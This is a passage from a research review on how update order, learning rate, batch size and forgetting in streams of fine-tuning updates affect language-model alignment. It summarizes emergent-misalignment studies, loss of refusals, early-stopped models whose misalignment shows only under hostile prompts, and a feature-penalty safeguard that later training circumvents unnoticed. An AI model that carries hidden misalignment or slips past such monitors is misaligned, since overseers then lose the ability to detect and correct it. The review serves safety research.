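The derivation assumed an optimizer without memory. Adam has memory, and *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this changes how the order gap scales with the learning rate. Adam feeds each gradient into a running average, m, through which it affects the weights over many steps. After 16 steps with β1 = 0.9, the gradient from the first step has had 81.5% of its full effect on the weights, and the gradient from the last step only 10%. Swapping two batches therefore changes how much each one has affected the weights by the end, even if the loss has no curvature.

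The order gap is proportional to η² under plain gradient descent and to η under Adam, so halving the learning rate η cuts the gap to a quarter in the first case and to half in the second. When Sweeney replayed different orders from one saved optimizer state, the standard deviation between the endpoints grew as the learning rate to the power 2.0 for plain gradient descent, 1.0 with momentum and 0.9 for AdamW.

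This result holds for short stretches of training, and Sweeney notes that independent reshuffling can average the effect out over many stretches. The missing effect of the last few gradients is merely delayed if the optimizer state carries over to the next update, but it is lost each time if the optimizer is reset after every update. With 1,200 steps per update, this loss mainly concerns the last ten or so batches.

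Shuffling noise is still visible in complete fine-tuning runs. Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with LoRA for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles for each. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.0042 in held-out loss, more than three times the average difference between the mixtures. A comparison of two single runs pointed the opposite way from the average 44% of the time. At a quarter of that learning rate the standard deviation was 0.0011, so it had fallen roughly in proportion. (The average difference between the mixtures also changed sign between these two learning rates, which is a warning against testing a condensed stream at one setting only.)

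Adam's other average, v, can carry hidden differences between models that look alike. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) compares models trained from the same ancestor by different routes. They met the paper's criteria for matching endpoints but responded differently to ten further updates. Swapping m between the endpoints, with the weights left alone, hardly changed the difference in response. Swapping v instead reversed it, from +0.197 to −0.127, so the other route became the more susceptible one. In another test, one route gave a loss the weight 0.8 for all 500 updates, while the other gave it 1.0 for half of them and 0.6 for the other half. The average weight was the same and the endpoints again passed as matched, but the later responses again differed. Condensing a stream of updates evens out bursts of feedback in a similar way to replacing the 1.0 and 0.6 weights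 with a constant 0.8.

### How far the one-step formula reaches

The formula describes two small steps, but an update contains hundreds or thousands. Sweeney's work on sequential learning tested whether the formula can still predict, over longer runs, which order (A then B or B then A) gives the lower loss on a third dataset, E. The predictor is the dot product of the Lie bracket at the starting weights and E's gradient. A negative value predicts a lower loss on E when A goes first.

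After one step of plain gradient descent per dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of 480 cases for supervised fine-tuning and in 98.9% of 356 cases for preference optimization, both on Qwen2.5-1.5B. After 20 steps per dataset it was right in 73.1% and 72.2%. Chance is 50%. The longest test used general text and Llama-3.2-1B, with 1,020 cases at each length:

| Steps per dataset | Correct, plain gradient descent | Correct, AdamW |
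|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | not reported |
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

So curvature at the starting point still carries information after 100 steps, although much less than at the beginning. Under AdamW the formula is close to useless because it omits the optimizer state, and a first attempt to include that state reached only 59.6% accuracy at ten steps. Order could still be important under AdamW, and in theory it should matter more there. Most of these experiments trained just two matrices in the model's last layer, 1 to 2% of the weights. Extending the training to eight layers lowered the accuracy to 80.9%.

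Order effects between pairs of datasets seem to add up in longer sequences, at least over short runs. With three datasets, summing the pairwise predictions identified the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of 200 trials. For a stream of 432 updates, this suggests that a laboratory could estimate, without running the whole stream, which pairs of updates are dangerous to swap or merge.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, found that such estimates may not transfer from one sample of data to the next. They measured order gaps on nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights, each with a LoRA adapter already trained on a mixture of five tasks. When they computed the prediction and the actual gap from the same batches, the median ratio between them was 1.002. But the prediction failed a harder, preregistered test, in which they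 estimated the Lie bracket on one sample, trained in both orders on a second, and measured the effect on a third.

They also looked for the learning rate at which the order gap reaches about 10% of the distance that the two steps cover together. This rate varied by a factor of about a thousand between models and pairs of tasks. In more than a third of the combinations, order began to matter at step sizes where the effect of each single step was still easy to predict. A condensation factor that is safe for one pair of updates can therefore be far too large for another, and checking single updates won't reveal the problem.

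Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested the formula over hundreds of steps on much smaller networks. Each network learned to tell apart two classes of images (say, the digits 0 and 1), then trained on another pair for about 370 to 470 steps of plain gradient descent. Kwapong calculated the size of the Lie bracket during the first 20 of those steps and used rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking, to measure how well it ranked the runs by how much of the first task they later forgot.

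On three image datasets where the network had learned the first task well, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.82, which is strong for a quantity that describes two steps. When forgetting was slow, the correlation also held up in a version that used no old data. That version used only the old task's gradient and its 20 sharpest directions of curvature, which Kwapong had saved when training on that task ended. A laboratory that has to delete old user feedback could store such a summary. When forgetting was fast, the summary soon went out of date.

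The formula failed on a small network that had only half learned the first task, with 78% accuracy, where the correlations were −0.11 and 0.29. Kwapong traced this to the old task's leftover gradient, which was almost as large as the new task's when forgetting was slow, compared with 2 to 7% of it in the well-learned cases. Moving along that gradient does damage that the Lie bracket doesn't capture, because the bracket measures curvature. The correlations also fell on sequences of five tasks, to between 0.15 and 0.65 for slow forgetting and to 0.13 or less for fast forgetting. A stream of short feedback updates probably resembles these failures more than the successes, because it is long and no update trains until its gradient vanishes.

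### Order as a signal

Batch order can be something a model learns from, as well as a source of error. The second-order term, H_B g_A, appears at every step. With random shuffling it points in a different direction each time, so the contributions mostly cancel. If neighbouring batches are repeatedly related in the same way, the contributions add up.

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) tested the effect of example order on a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 9,973. The training set had 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of all possible sums, and every run saw the same examples equally often. When the examples were reshuffled for each pass through the data, the model answered 0.30% of unseen sums correctly after 5,000 passes. With either of two fixed orders, it reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 passes. One order was carefully designed, and the other was a random shuffle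 repeated in every pass. Sorting the examples by their answers prevented learning altogether.

If this carried over to streams, pooling and reshuffling months of feedback would remove something the original model had learned from, and nobody could find out what by reading the data. There are good reasons to think the effect would be much smaller. In an easier version, with sums modulo 97 and 26.5% of the possible examples, fresh shuffling also worked, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster, in a single run of each. Order made the difference when there were too few examples to teach the task by themselves. The fixed orders also repeated hundreds of times, while a deployed model usually trains on each piece of feedback once or a few times. A stream could still have a repeating rhythm, such as office work by day and personal conversations at night, and a merged update covering sixty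 hours would mix the two.

### From a gap in the weights to a gap in values

The mathematics proves that merged and separate steps end at different weights, but not that the models behave differently. As with the query and key matrices that Kim rescaled, many pairs of matrices can express the same LoRA adapter, and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko stress that the distances they measured depend on which pair the optimizer uses.

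Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, found that the order gap in a language model's output was concentrated on a small number of tokens. For code and news articles, these included names such as "Facebook" and "Washington", and for code and legal texts, many were digits. Reducing the weight of the ten most affected tokens during training closed a median of 32% of the gap in loss between the two orders on Qwen-3-4B. Sweeney could also use the difference between two models' weights, together with the Lie bracket, to tell which model had trained in which order in 92% of 72 cases.

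But when both models went through the same further training on a third kind of text, the trace faded to a median of 27% of its original size after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. This is the best evidence here for low path dependence, and it resembles the behavior of the one-parameter model with a single solution. However, it covers only the trace of two single steps, measured along one direction, so it would miss a difference that had moved into other directions. The two kinds of text also did not pull the model toward opposite answers to the same question, as conflicting feedback on values can.

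The formula suggests when swapping two steps is likely to change a model's values. For any smooth measure of behaviour, such as the probability of refusing a request, the change caused by the swap is roughly the dot product of the order gap with that measure's gradient. Swapping two batches about unrelated matters will tend to have little effect on refusals, but swapping two that both concern refusals and conflict is much more likely to change them. The average effect over all pairs of updates could therefore be small even if order matters a lot for the few pairs that affect values.

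Measuring this may not require a new method. Sweeney points out that E can be a dataset that measures an ability the developer wants to protect. The developer can then use the sign of the prediction to see which order of two updates harms that ability less, and its size to estimate the difference. E could presumably also be a set of dangerous requests paired with proper refusals. The published tests used ordinary text, instructions and general preference data, and they measured loss.

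## What experiments show about update size and alignment

Safety researchers often change the size of fine-tuning steps, usually to protect a model rather than to save time. Two of their results seem to disagree. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, chose better optimizer settings and cut a chat model's unsafe answers after fine-tuning on harmless data from 16% to about 5%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice under a range of learning-rate schedules, and none gave a clearly better-behaved model without a higher training loss.

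If optimizer settings affect a model's values only through the loss, a laboratory could match the loss and mostly stop worrying about step size. But if the settings also have a separate effect, training on a condensed stream with larger steps could produce different values than training on the full stream, however well the model fits the data.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Kim and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests. They fine-tuned it on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 ordinary instructions with answers, and then sent it 520 harmful requests. An answer counted as safe if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "illegal", and as unsafe otherwise. With a standard recipe (AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00002, 16 examples per step), 83 of the 520 answers (15.96%) were unsafe.

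They then tried other settings:

| Setting | Values tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 |
| Batches per optimizer step (gradient accumulation) | 1, 5, 10, 20 |
| Epochs | 1 to 10 |

Runs that learned slowly got extra epochs. Larger batches, lower learning rates and more gradient accumulation tended to reduce unsafe answers. With the best settings, 24 answers (4.62%) were unsafe, and the MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89. MT-Bench tests instruction following, with a judge model scoring answers from 1 to 10. On Alpaca, a larger instruction dataset, the best settings cut unsafe answers from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

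Gradient accumulation is a small-scale form of condensing. It adds up the gradients of several batches before changing the weights, so accumulating 20 batches turns 900 steps per epoch into 45. Kim and colleagues varied it separately from the learning rate, whereas the scaling rules would raise the rate along with the effective batch size. A laboratory that merged a stream's steps this way would probably get a model that refuses more dangerous requests than the deployed one does, and would then underestimate the drift it wanted to study.

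The size of the improvement depends on the test. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests, the best settings lowered the unsafe share only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The tuned model also did worse on harmless requests that look suspicious, scoring 74.8 instead of 80.5, so some of the gain may come from refusing more often in general. Likewise, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 gave far fewer unsafe answers to the 520 requests (63% down to 13%, and 49% down to 18%) but scored lower on the harmless ones. The 11-point drop on Dolly may be partly seed noise, since changing only the seed made a nine-point difference in the worst case of the evaluation-consistency study discussed earlier, although that study used a different model and measure.

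### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that needs no search over settings. Alongside the weights θ being trained, the program keeps a running average that starts at the original model:

θ_avg(t) = μ · θ_avg(t−1) + (1 − μ) · θ(t)

The averaged model is the better choice for deployment. With μ = 0.25, 2.70% of its answers were unsafe after training on Dolly, and it scored 4.33 on MT-Bench. With μ = 0.4, none of its answers were unsafe, but its MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. With μ = 0.01, 10.19% were unsafe.

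They attribute the effect to the original model's safety knowledge, which the average is supposed to retain. The printed formula doesn't support this explanation. After t steps, the original weights make up a share μ^t of the average. For μ = 0.25, that share is less than a millionth after ten steps, and an epoch on Dolly has about 900 steps. By the formula, the averaged model should be almost identical to the weights from the last step or two, and nearly as unsafe. Perhaps the training code pulled the weights toward the original model in a way the formula leaves out.

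Whatever the mechanism, the protection depends on the number of steps. When Kim and colleagues updated the average every tenth step instead of every step, the unsafe share was 12.69% instead of 2.70%. A developer using this method in a live stream could not merge the stream's steps and expect the same protection.

### How far the weights move

Kim and colleagues suggest that refusals survive only in a fairly narrow region around the original weights, which they call a "safety basin" (a term from earlier work), and that large steps move a model out of it. Across their runs, the share of unsafe responses rose with the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights. They also added random noise to the original weights without any training. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's refusals had disappeared, while its MT-Bench score was declining only slowly.

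This matters for a long stream of updates because small displacements add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each harmless update shifts every weight at random with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The variances of independent shifts add, so the standard deviation of the total shift reaches the 0.004 threshold after (0.004/0.0002)² = 400 updates. A model trained on a stream of 432 updates would keep its refusals until near the end, then lose them. Condensing the stream by a factor of 12, by pooling the data into larger batches but keeping each update's step count and learning rate, leaves 36 updates. The total shift would then have a standard deviation of 0.0002 · √36 = 0.0012, well below the threshold, and the model would keep its refusals.

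Real updates aren't independent random shifts, and two of Kim and colleagues' results show that the distance the weights move doesn't fully explain the damage to safety. A penalty on large weight changes should have worked if distance did the damage, but it lowered the share of unsafe answers only to 14.42% on Dolly and left it at 18.46% on Alpaca. After training on 15,000 examples from a third instruction dataset, ORCA, about as many as in Dolly, the model gave no unsafe answers, and after 50,000 it gave one in 520. Kim and colleagues don't report how far ORCA moved the weights, but unless it moved them much less than the other datasets did, the content of harmless data accounts for a good part of the damage.

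Zhang and colleagues found that even training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most down-voted answers to the same questions. A stream of user feedback may therefore not be harmless, and a laboratory can't assume that updates without visibly bad examples leave a model's values unchanged, or that they do so equally at every step size.

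### Harmful data and the training loss

To test learning-rate schedules, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. They used two families of schedules. In the cosine schedules, the learning rate warms up for 5, 30 or 80 steps and then declines along a smooth curve, in some runs with restarts. In the cyclic schedules, it rises and falls repeatedly, with peaks that either stay the same or shrink. They ran both families at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003.

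Judge models then scored the answers to various questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). Zhang and colleagues reported the largest score difference between any two runs where the run with the better score also had the lower training loss. A large difference would mean that some schedule had taught the model the financial advice while causing less of the broader harm.

The largest differences were 17.0 points on the 24 questions used in the original research on emergent misalignment, 4.1 on 200 everyday user questions and 2.1 on 320 questions about harmful matters. These are different questions, so the number of questions may not be the only reason for the decline. But the difference also shrank when they took larger samples from a single set:

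| Number of questions | Everyday questions | Harmfulness questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | not run |
| 320 | not run | 2.1 |

Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so if the 15.7 points at 24 questions were only noise, they would shrink to about 4.3 at 320. The measured difference fell further. The 17 points on the original questions are therefore probably mostly noise, and a laboratory that compared a condensed stream with a full one on two dozen questions could easily find a difference that large where none exists.

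Training loss, however, predicted the scores well. Its correlation with the harmlessness score was 0.83 on the original questions, 0.75 on the 320 harmfulness questions and 0.51 on the 200 everyday ones. In most of the other combinations of models and data, misalignment also rose steadily as the loss fell.

This is good evidence that rearranging the learning rate within a run changes little, but weaker evidence about step size. Cyclic runs at the same peak rate had almost the same loss curves, and the cosine runs also ended close together, so the schedules didn't make training very different. The rates differed only by a factor of three. The average score on the harmfulness questions was 22 out of 100, so every run was badly misaligned and there was limited room for one to be much worse than another.

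### Whether the two results conflict

Step size may affect alignment mainly through how far training goes. A lower learning rate, a larger batch at the same learning rate, and more gradient accumulation all make the weights move less per epoch. Kim and colleagues' safer models may therefore have learned less from Dolly. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' runs, in which the models that had learned less from the financial advice were also less misaligned.

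Kim and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving the slow runs more epochs and comparing models at similar MT-Bench scores. But MT-Bench measures general instruction following, which Llama-2-7B-Chat could already do before fine-tuning on Dolly, so a run that barely fitted Dolly could score as well as one that fitted it closely. They report no training loss, so nobody can place their runs on a curve like the one from Zhang and colleagues.

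Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, once at the default learning rate and once at 3% of it. The slow run kept 97.7% of the skill at writing insecure code, but its misalignment, measured as the gap to a model trained on secure code, was 76.5% lower, at 0.56 points on a ten-point scale instead of 2.38. The skill probably reached its ceiling early, and the default run then kept reducing its loss without a measurable change in the skill score. Comparing skill alone can therefore be misleading, because it makes the difference in misalignment look like a large effect of step size on two models that had learned the same thing.

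Kim and colleagues found that at the high learning rate of 0.00005, the share of unsafe responses was already high early in training and stayed high over further epochs. If the damage had followed the fit to the data, it should have kept growing with every pass. A lower rate reduced the share from 15.56% to 8.56% at a similar MT-Bench score. The pattern looks more like harm from a few large early steps, which a narrow safe region would produce, but no loss curve is available to settle the question.

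Neither experiment varied the order of the data, or split the data into a series of updates and compared the result with one merged update. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the batch size either. Kim and colleagues did, but they did not test a larger batch with a proportionately higher learning rate, which is the combination that condensing requires. The experiments also used different kinds of data, which may matter more than any setting. In one, the model could lose its refusals only as a side effect of training on harmless data, while in the other it was trained on examples of bad advice.

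### When misalignment appears

If the harm depends on the amount of training, we also need to know when in training it begins. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch of 43 steps. As a control, they trained the same models on secure code. Each version then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, including one about what the model would do to someone who betrayed it, and a judge model scored the completions for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one.

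Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both random seeds. Three more were misaligned with only one seed. A laboratory that tested condensing on one of those three, with one run using it and one without, might well conclude that condensing had caused or removed misalignment when the difference came from the seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout and looked for the last one at which the insecure model was not yet significantly worse. The seven cases of misalignment came out as follows:

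| Last safe step (of 40) | Model and run | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93% |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% |
| 12 | Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75% |
| 24 | Qwen3-235B, first seed | 97% |
| 28 | Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87% |
| 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100% |
| 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 99% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before they showed misalignment. The method tends to date misalignment late, because a small early difference may be real without being statistically significant. Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all it would about insecure code by step 8 and became misaligned during the remaining 32 steps.

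A stream of feedback could easily include a phase of overtraining. If users keep rewarding the same trait for months, the model may learn it in the first few dozen updates and overtrain on it for the rest of the stream. A condensed version that moves the weights too little in total would stop before that phase. If DeepSeek-V3.1's 43 steps were cut to five at the same learning rate, the weights would move less than they had when the model was still safe in the full run, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that training on insecure code is harmless.

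The timing depends on the subject, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. The last safe checkpoint came at steps 1 to 4, when an average of 39% of the fall in training loss was complete. (The 93% for code measures skill, not loss, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the step counts are.) Medical recklessness is close to what the alignment test measures, so learning the advice was more or less the same as becoming misaligned. For feedback that bears directly on values, there may be no harmless early phase, in which case even a strongly undertrained condensed stream would show some of the drift.

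Schreiber and Goldstein also tried something close to a stream of small updates. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned no intermediate checkpoints, so they tried to make their own by training GPT-4o on consecutive portions of the data, for example 100 examples and then the next 100. Small portions produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped past the point where misalignment began, so they abandoned the approach as impractical. The attempt illustrates how, in any stream of small updates, each update can pass a before-and-after test while the series as a whole changes the model a lot.

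A model whose training is stopped early can still have picked up misalignment that ordinary use does not reveal. When instructed to be "evil", the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, fairly close to the secure-code control (36%) and well below the fully trained model (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was closer to its fully trained version. Under hostile instructions it was misaligned 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the control. It had acquired most of the misalignment by step 12 or 24 but, like the models that had read about Ducky, did not show it in ordinary use.

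### Longer training past a safeguard

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied what happens when a safeguard holds for a while and training goes on. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one epoch, 40% of its answers to 29 unrelated test prompts were misaligned, compared with none before. (That an 8-billion-weight model went wrong so easily suggests that the size threshold in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs depends on the data.)

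Their safeguard works on the model's internal features, patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from one of the middle layers. They compared a misaligned model with the original, tested the features whose activity had changed, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original and correct it in the misaligned model. During fine-tuning, a penalty applies whenever one of these features moves further in the harmful direction than in the original model. When they also froze all the layers above the penalized one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and the model still learned the financial advice as well as before.

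Misalignment came back with more epochs of training, even with strong penalties. One run reached about 32% misalignment after two epochs. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 penalized features were still inactive, and a developer watching only the penalty would not have noticed the problem. Further tests suggested that other features, in the same layer or earlier ones, were doing a similar job. Blocking a larger set of 100 features kept misalignment lower.

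The longer runs also used a different learning-rate schedule. The one-epoch runs started at 0.000075 and declined linearly to zero, while the longer runs stayed at 0.0000375, which is the average of the declining rate. The learning rates therefore add up to the same total over the first epoch, but by the end of the second epoch the longer runs have accumulated twice that total. The relapse is thus evidence about the amount of training, not about how it was divided into larger or smaller steps. Ustaomeroglu and Qu note that none of their conclusions rest on comparing the first epochs.

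The relapse suggests that, when condensing updates, it is risky to shorten the stream to save compute. In an experiment that ran only the equivalent of the first epoch, the safeguard would appear to work.

### What a larger step does at matched loss

Comparing two runs after the same number of steps or epochs mixes up the effect of step size with how far training has progressed. Comparing them at matched training loss, where they fit the training data equally well, avoids this. One can save checkpoints from both runs and plot the share of misaligned answers against training loss. If both sets of points fall on one curve, larger steps only move the model along it faster. If the points for the larger steps lie above the other run's, larger steps produce more misalignment at the same loss.

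Some arithmetic shows what to expect. Suppose that the weights make steady progress along the true gradient, which lowers the loss, and also stray at random in directions that the loss barely depends on. Under Adam, when the gradients are noisy, k steps with learning rate η and batch size B give roughly

progress ∝ k · η · √B

stray distance ∝ η · √k

If two runs stop at the same progress, and so at about the same loss, then k is proportional to 1/(η√B), and

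stray distance at matched loss ∝ √η / B^(1/4)

For a dataset of Dolly's size, with 900 steps of 16 examples as the starting point, this gives:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps to the same loss | Epochs needed | Stray distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 16 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| 4η | 16 | 225 | 0.25 | 2 |
| η | 256 | 225 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4η | 256 | 56 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the learning rate alone doubles the stray distance at the same loss, while raising the batch size alone halves it but takes four epochs. Only raising both according to the square-root rule for merging steps, as in the last row, keeps the amount of data and the stray distance the same.

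This explanation fits Kim and colleagues' results quite well. Their large-batch runs used a low learning rate and extra epochs, which should reduce random movement for the same amount of learning, and their noise experiment suggests that such movement destroys refusals before general ability. It would also explain why the high learning rate of 0.00005 did damage so early. But it can't explain why training on ORCA was harmless, and no published comparison at matched loss confirms it.

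In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, tripling the learning rate should have increased the stray distance at matched loss by a factor of about 1.7, but they found no sign of extra harm. One plausible explanation is that, with financial advice, the misalignment comes from what the examples teach, and any harm from straying is too small to notice beside it. Their measure may also have been unable to detect a difference. It counts only pairs in which the run with the lower loss behaved better. The runs at the higher rate probably ended at a lower loss and behaved worse, so few of the counted pairs would have compared the two rates.

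The effect of larger updates seems to depend on the data. When the examples themselves teach the harmful behaviour, a larger step probably makes little difference at the same loss, perhaps a few points out of 100. When the data are harmless and the risk is that the model stops refusing harmful requests, raising the learning rate without the batch size probably makes the model less safe at the same loss, although the direct evidence is one set of experiments that did not measure the loss. Theory predicts no difference in either case if the learning rate and batch size rise together in the right proportion, but none of these experiments tested this.

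Matching the loss also doesn't guarantee the same values. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalized and unpenalized models learned the financial advice about equally well, but the penalized model gave misaligned answers 3% of the time and the unpenalized one 38%. Finding the better solution took a deliberate penalty, and Zhang and colleagues never reached such a solution with the schedules they tried, which is some reassurance that a change in step size won't lead to one by accident. In a real stream, though, an earlier round of safety training or an unusual month of feedback might act as a similar penalty, and then we could no longer tell from the loss which solution the condensed stream had reached.

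## Forgetting: which parts of a stream the final model keeps

Because of catastrophic forgetting, what the final model keeps depends on when each lesson arrived in the stream. Suppose users object in the first week to answers that help people track a partner's phone, and no later feedback touches the subject. The day-90 model will refuse such requests only if the lesson survives about 400 later updates. If a lab instead pools and shuffles the whole stream, some examples of the lesson will come near the end of training, so the condensed model will probably keep it and look safer than the deployed one.

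In a crude model of this effect, each update leaves a fraction r of every earlier lesson in place, so a lesson from n updates ago has weight rⁿ in the final model. With r = 0.99 and 432 updates, the first update has 1.3% of the weight of the last, and the most recent two weeks account for half of what the model retains from the stream. Pooling and shuffling everything gives all the updates equal weight, which makes the first update's share about 17 times as large as in the full stream and reduces the last update's share to less than a quarter of what it was.

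Merging only a few neighbouring updates does less damage. For twelve updates in a row, with the weight of the newest set to 1:

| Fraction kept per update (r) | Oldest of the 12, trained separately | Newest of the 12, trained separately | Each of the 12, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.17 |

A lesson lasts roughly 1/(1 − r) updates, which is 100 in the first row and 10 in the second. Merging preserves the balance between lessons if κ is much smaller than 1/(1 − r). Real lessons fade at different rates because later feedback refreshes some and contradicts others, so a laboratory would have to measure r for the lessons it cares about.

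### From shared weights to changed answers

A language model has no separate compartment for each lesson. Fine-tuning changes matrices that every input passes through, so feedback on tax questions also alters the calculation for a question about friendship. In simplified form, a layer multiplies its input k by a weight matrix W. If later training turns k into k′ and W into W′, the layer's output for an old question changes by

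k′W′ − kW = k(W′ − W) + (k′ − k)W′

The first term comes from the layer's own weights. The second comes from earlier layers, which now pass on a different input. If the input k goes from 2 to 2.2 and the weight W from 3 to 3.1, the output rises by 0.82, from 6 to 6.82, and 0.62 of that 0.82 comes from the changed input. A layer can therefore respond differently to an old question even if its own weights stay the same.

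A language model scores every possible next token from its last internal representation of the text. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) derives that if this scoring step stays fixed, the correct token's lead over a rival in an old answer shrinks by exactly as much as the representation has drifted toward the rival. Drift in other directions doesn't affect that lead. If the correct token leads by 2 points and each update reduces the lead by half a point, the fourth update produces a tie and the fifth changes the answer. A model that always gives its most likely answer could suddenly lose a refusal this way.

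To measure the drift, Wu taught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion weights in its main network, to inflect words in seven languages, one after another: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. Each language got 5,000 examples and 125 optimizer steps. Wu ran this stream in three ways. In the first, Wu trained a single LoRA adapter on all seven languages. In the second, Wu trained a fresh adapter for each language and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next. In the third, Wu trained only a memory table, in which the model looks up entries for the two- and three-token sequences in its input.

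| After all seven languages | One shared adapter | Fresh merged adapters | Memory table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the representation of maths problems | 97% | 64% | 26% |
| Change in the representation of earlier languages' test inputs | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Rise in loss on earlier languages | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Fall in exact-match accuracy on earlier languages (points) | 11.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
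| Final accuracy on all seven | 65.8% | 69.0% | 56.9% |

Drift on inputs from the old languages predicted which method would forget most, but drift on the maths problems did not. Across the 18 combinations of language and method, drift on the old languages' inputs had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss. A laboratory that compares a condensed model with a full one only on general text could therefore conclude that they match when they have retained different parts of their training.

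The memory table shows why. Ordinary maths text rarely uses the entries that the language exercises change, so the model barely changes there. But the exercises share entries with one another, including those for the standard chat formatting around every question, and each new language overwrites them. (The table's small loss of accuracy is also partly an illusion, because it never learned Sami or Navajo well enough to have much to lose.)

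If two lessons used entirely separate entries, training on one would not affect the other and their order would not matter. *Retrievable Gradients* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in another way. Its system computes a gradient for each document, always from the same starting weights, and stores it. When a question arrives, the system adds up the gradients of the relevant documents, changes the weights temporarily, answers, and changes them back. Reordering the documents has no effect because the gradients are simply summed. Ordinary retraining on feedback neither keeps lessons in separate entries nor computes every gradient from the same starting weights.

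Condensing also affects the two LoRA methods differently. A shared adapter of rank 16 can change each matrix by at most rank 16 in total, so later lessons have to reuse the space of earlier ones. Fresh adapters can add up to 16 more each time, which Wu gives as one reason why they forget less. Over 432 updates, they could reach the full rank of a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix. Condensing to 36 updates limits the total to rank 576, which may be enough but leaves less room to keep the lessons separate.

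Wu also found that successive updates partly undo one another. If the changes from the seven languages had been unrelated, the squared drift on maths problems would have roughly equalled the sum of their squares. It was only 56% of that sum for the shared adapter and 41% for the fresh ones. Merging two opposing updates avoids moving the model one way and then back, as it did in the one-parameter model. In the full stream, that back-and-forth movement could still flip an old answer that later training does nothing to restore.

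With the shared adapter, correct answers fell from 23 to 8 out of 64 in Navajo and from 32 to 22 in Sami, while Macedonian, the second-to-last language, lost only 2 of 59. This fits the idea that models forget most what they learned earliest. But Sami and Navajo were also the languages the model had learned least well, and Wu ran only one order with one seed, so we can't separate the effects of age and difficulty.

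### One stream in two orders

Running the same tasks forward and backward separates them. In *Stabilizing Language Models under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model four sets of invented facts, A to D, in that order and in reverse, and measured the loss on test questions. The model has 219 million weights and fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

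They also ran both orders with a safeguard meant to preserve the model's old behaviour. It stores 64 prompts from each earlier task, without their answers. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the current model answers these prompts. During training, a KL penalty keeps the new model's predictions on those answers close to the frozen copy's.

| Training | Loss on D, learned last | Loss on D, learned first | Average loss, A to D | Average loss, D to A |
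|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.439 | 2.117 | 2.927 | 2.168 |
| Anchored to old behaviour | 0.318 | 0.409 | 1.114 | 0.891 |
| All four tasks at once | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

Without the safeguard, the model's loss on the same facts was almost five times as high when it learned them first as when it learned them last. The gap between the two average losses is less certain because they varied a lot between seeds, but the gap on D is much too large to be due to chance.

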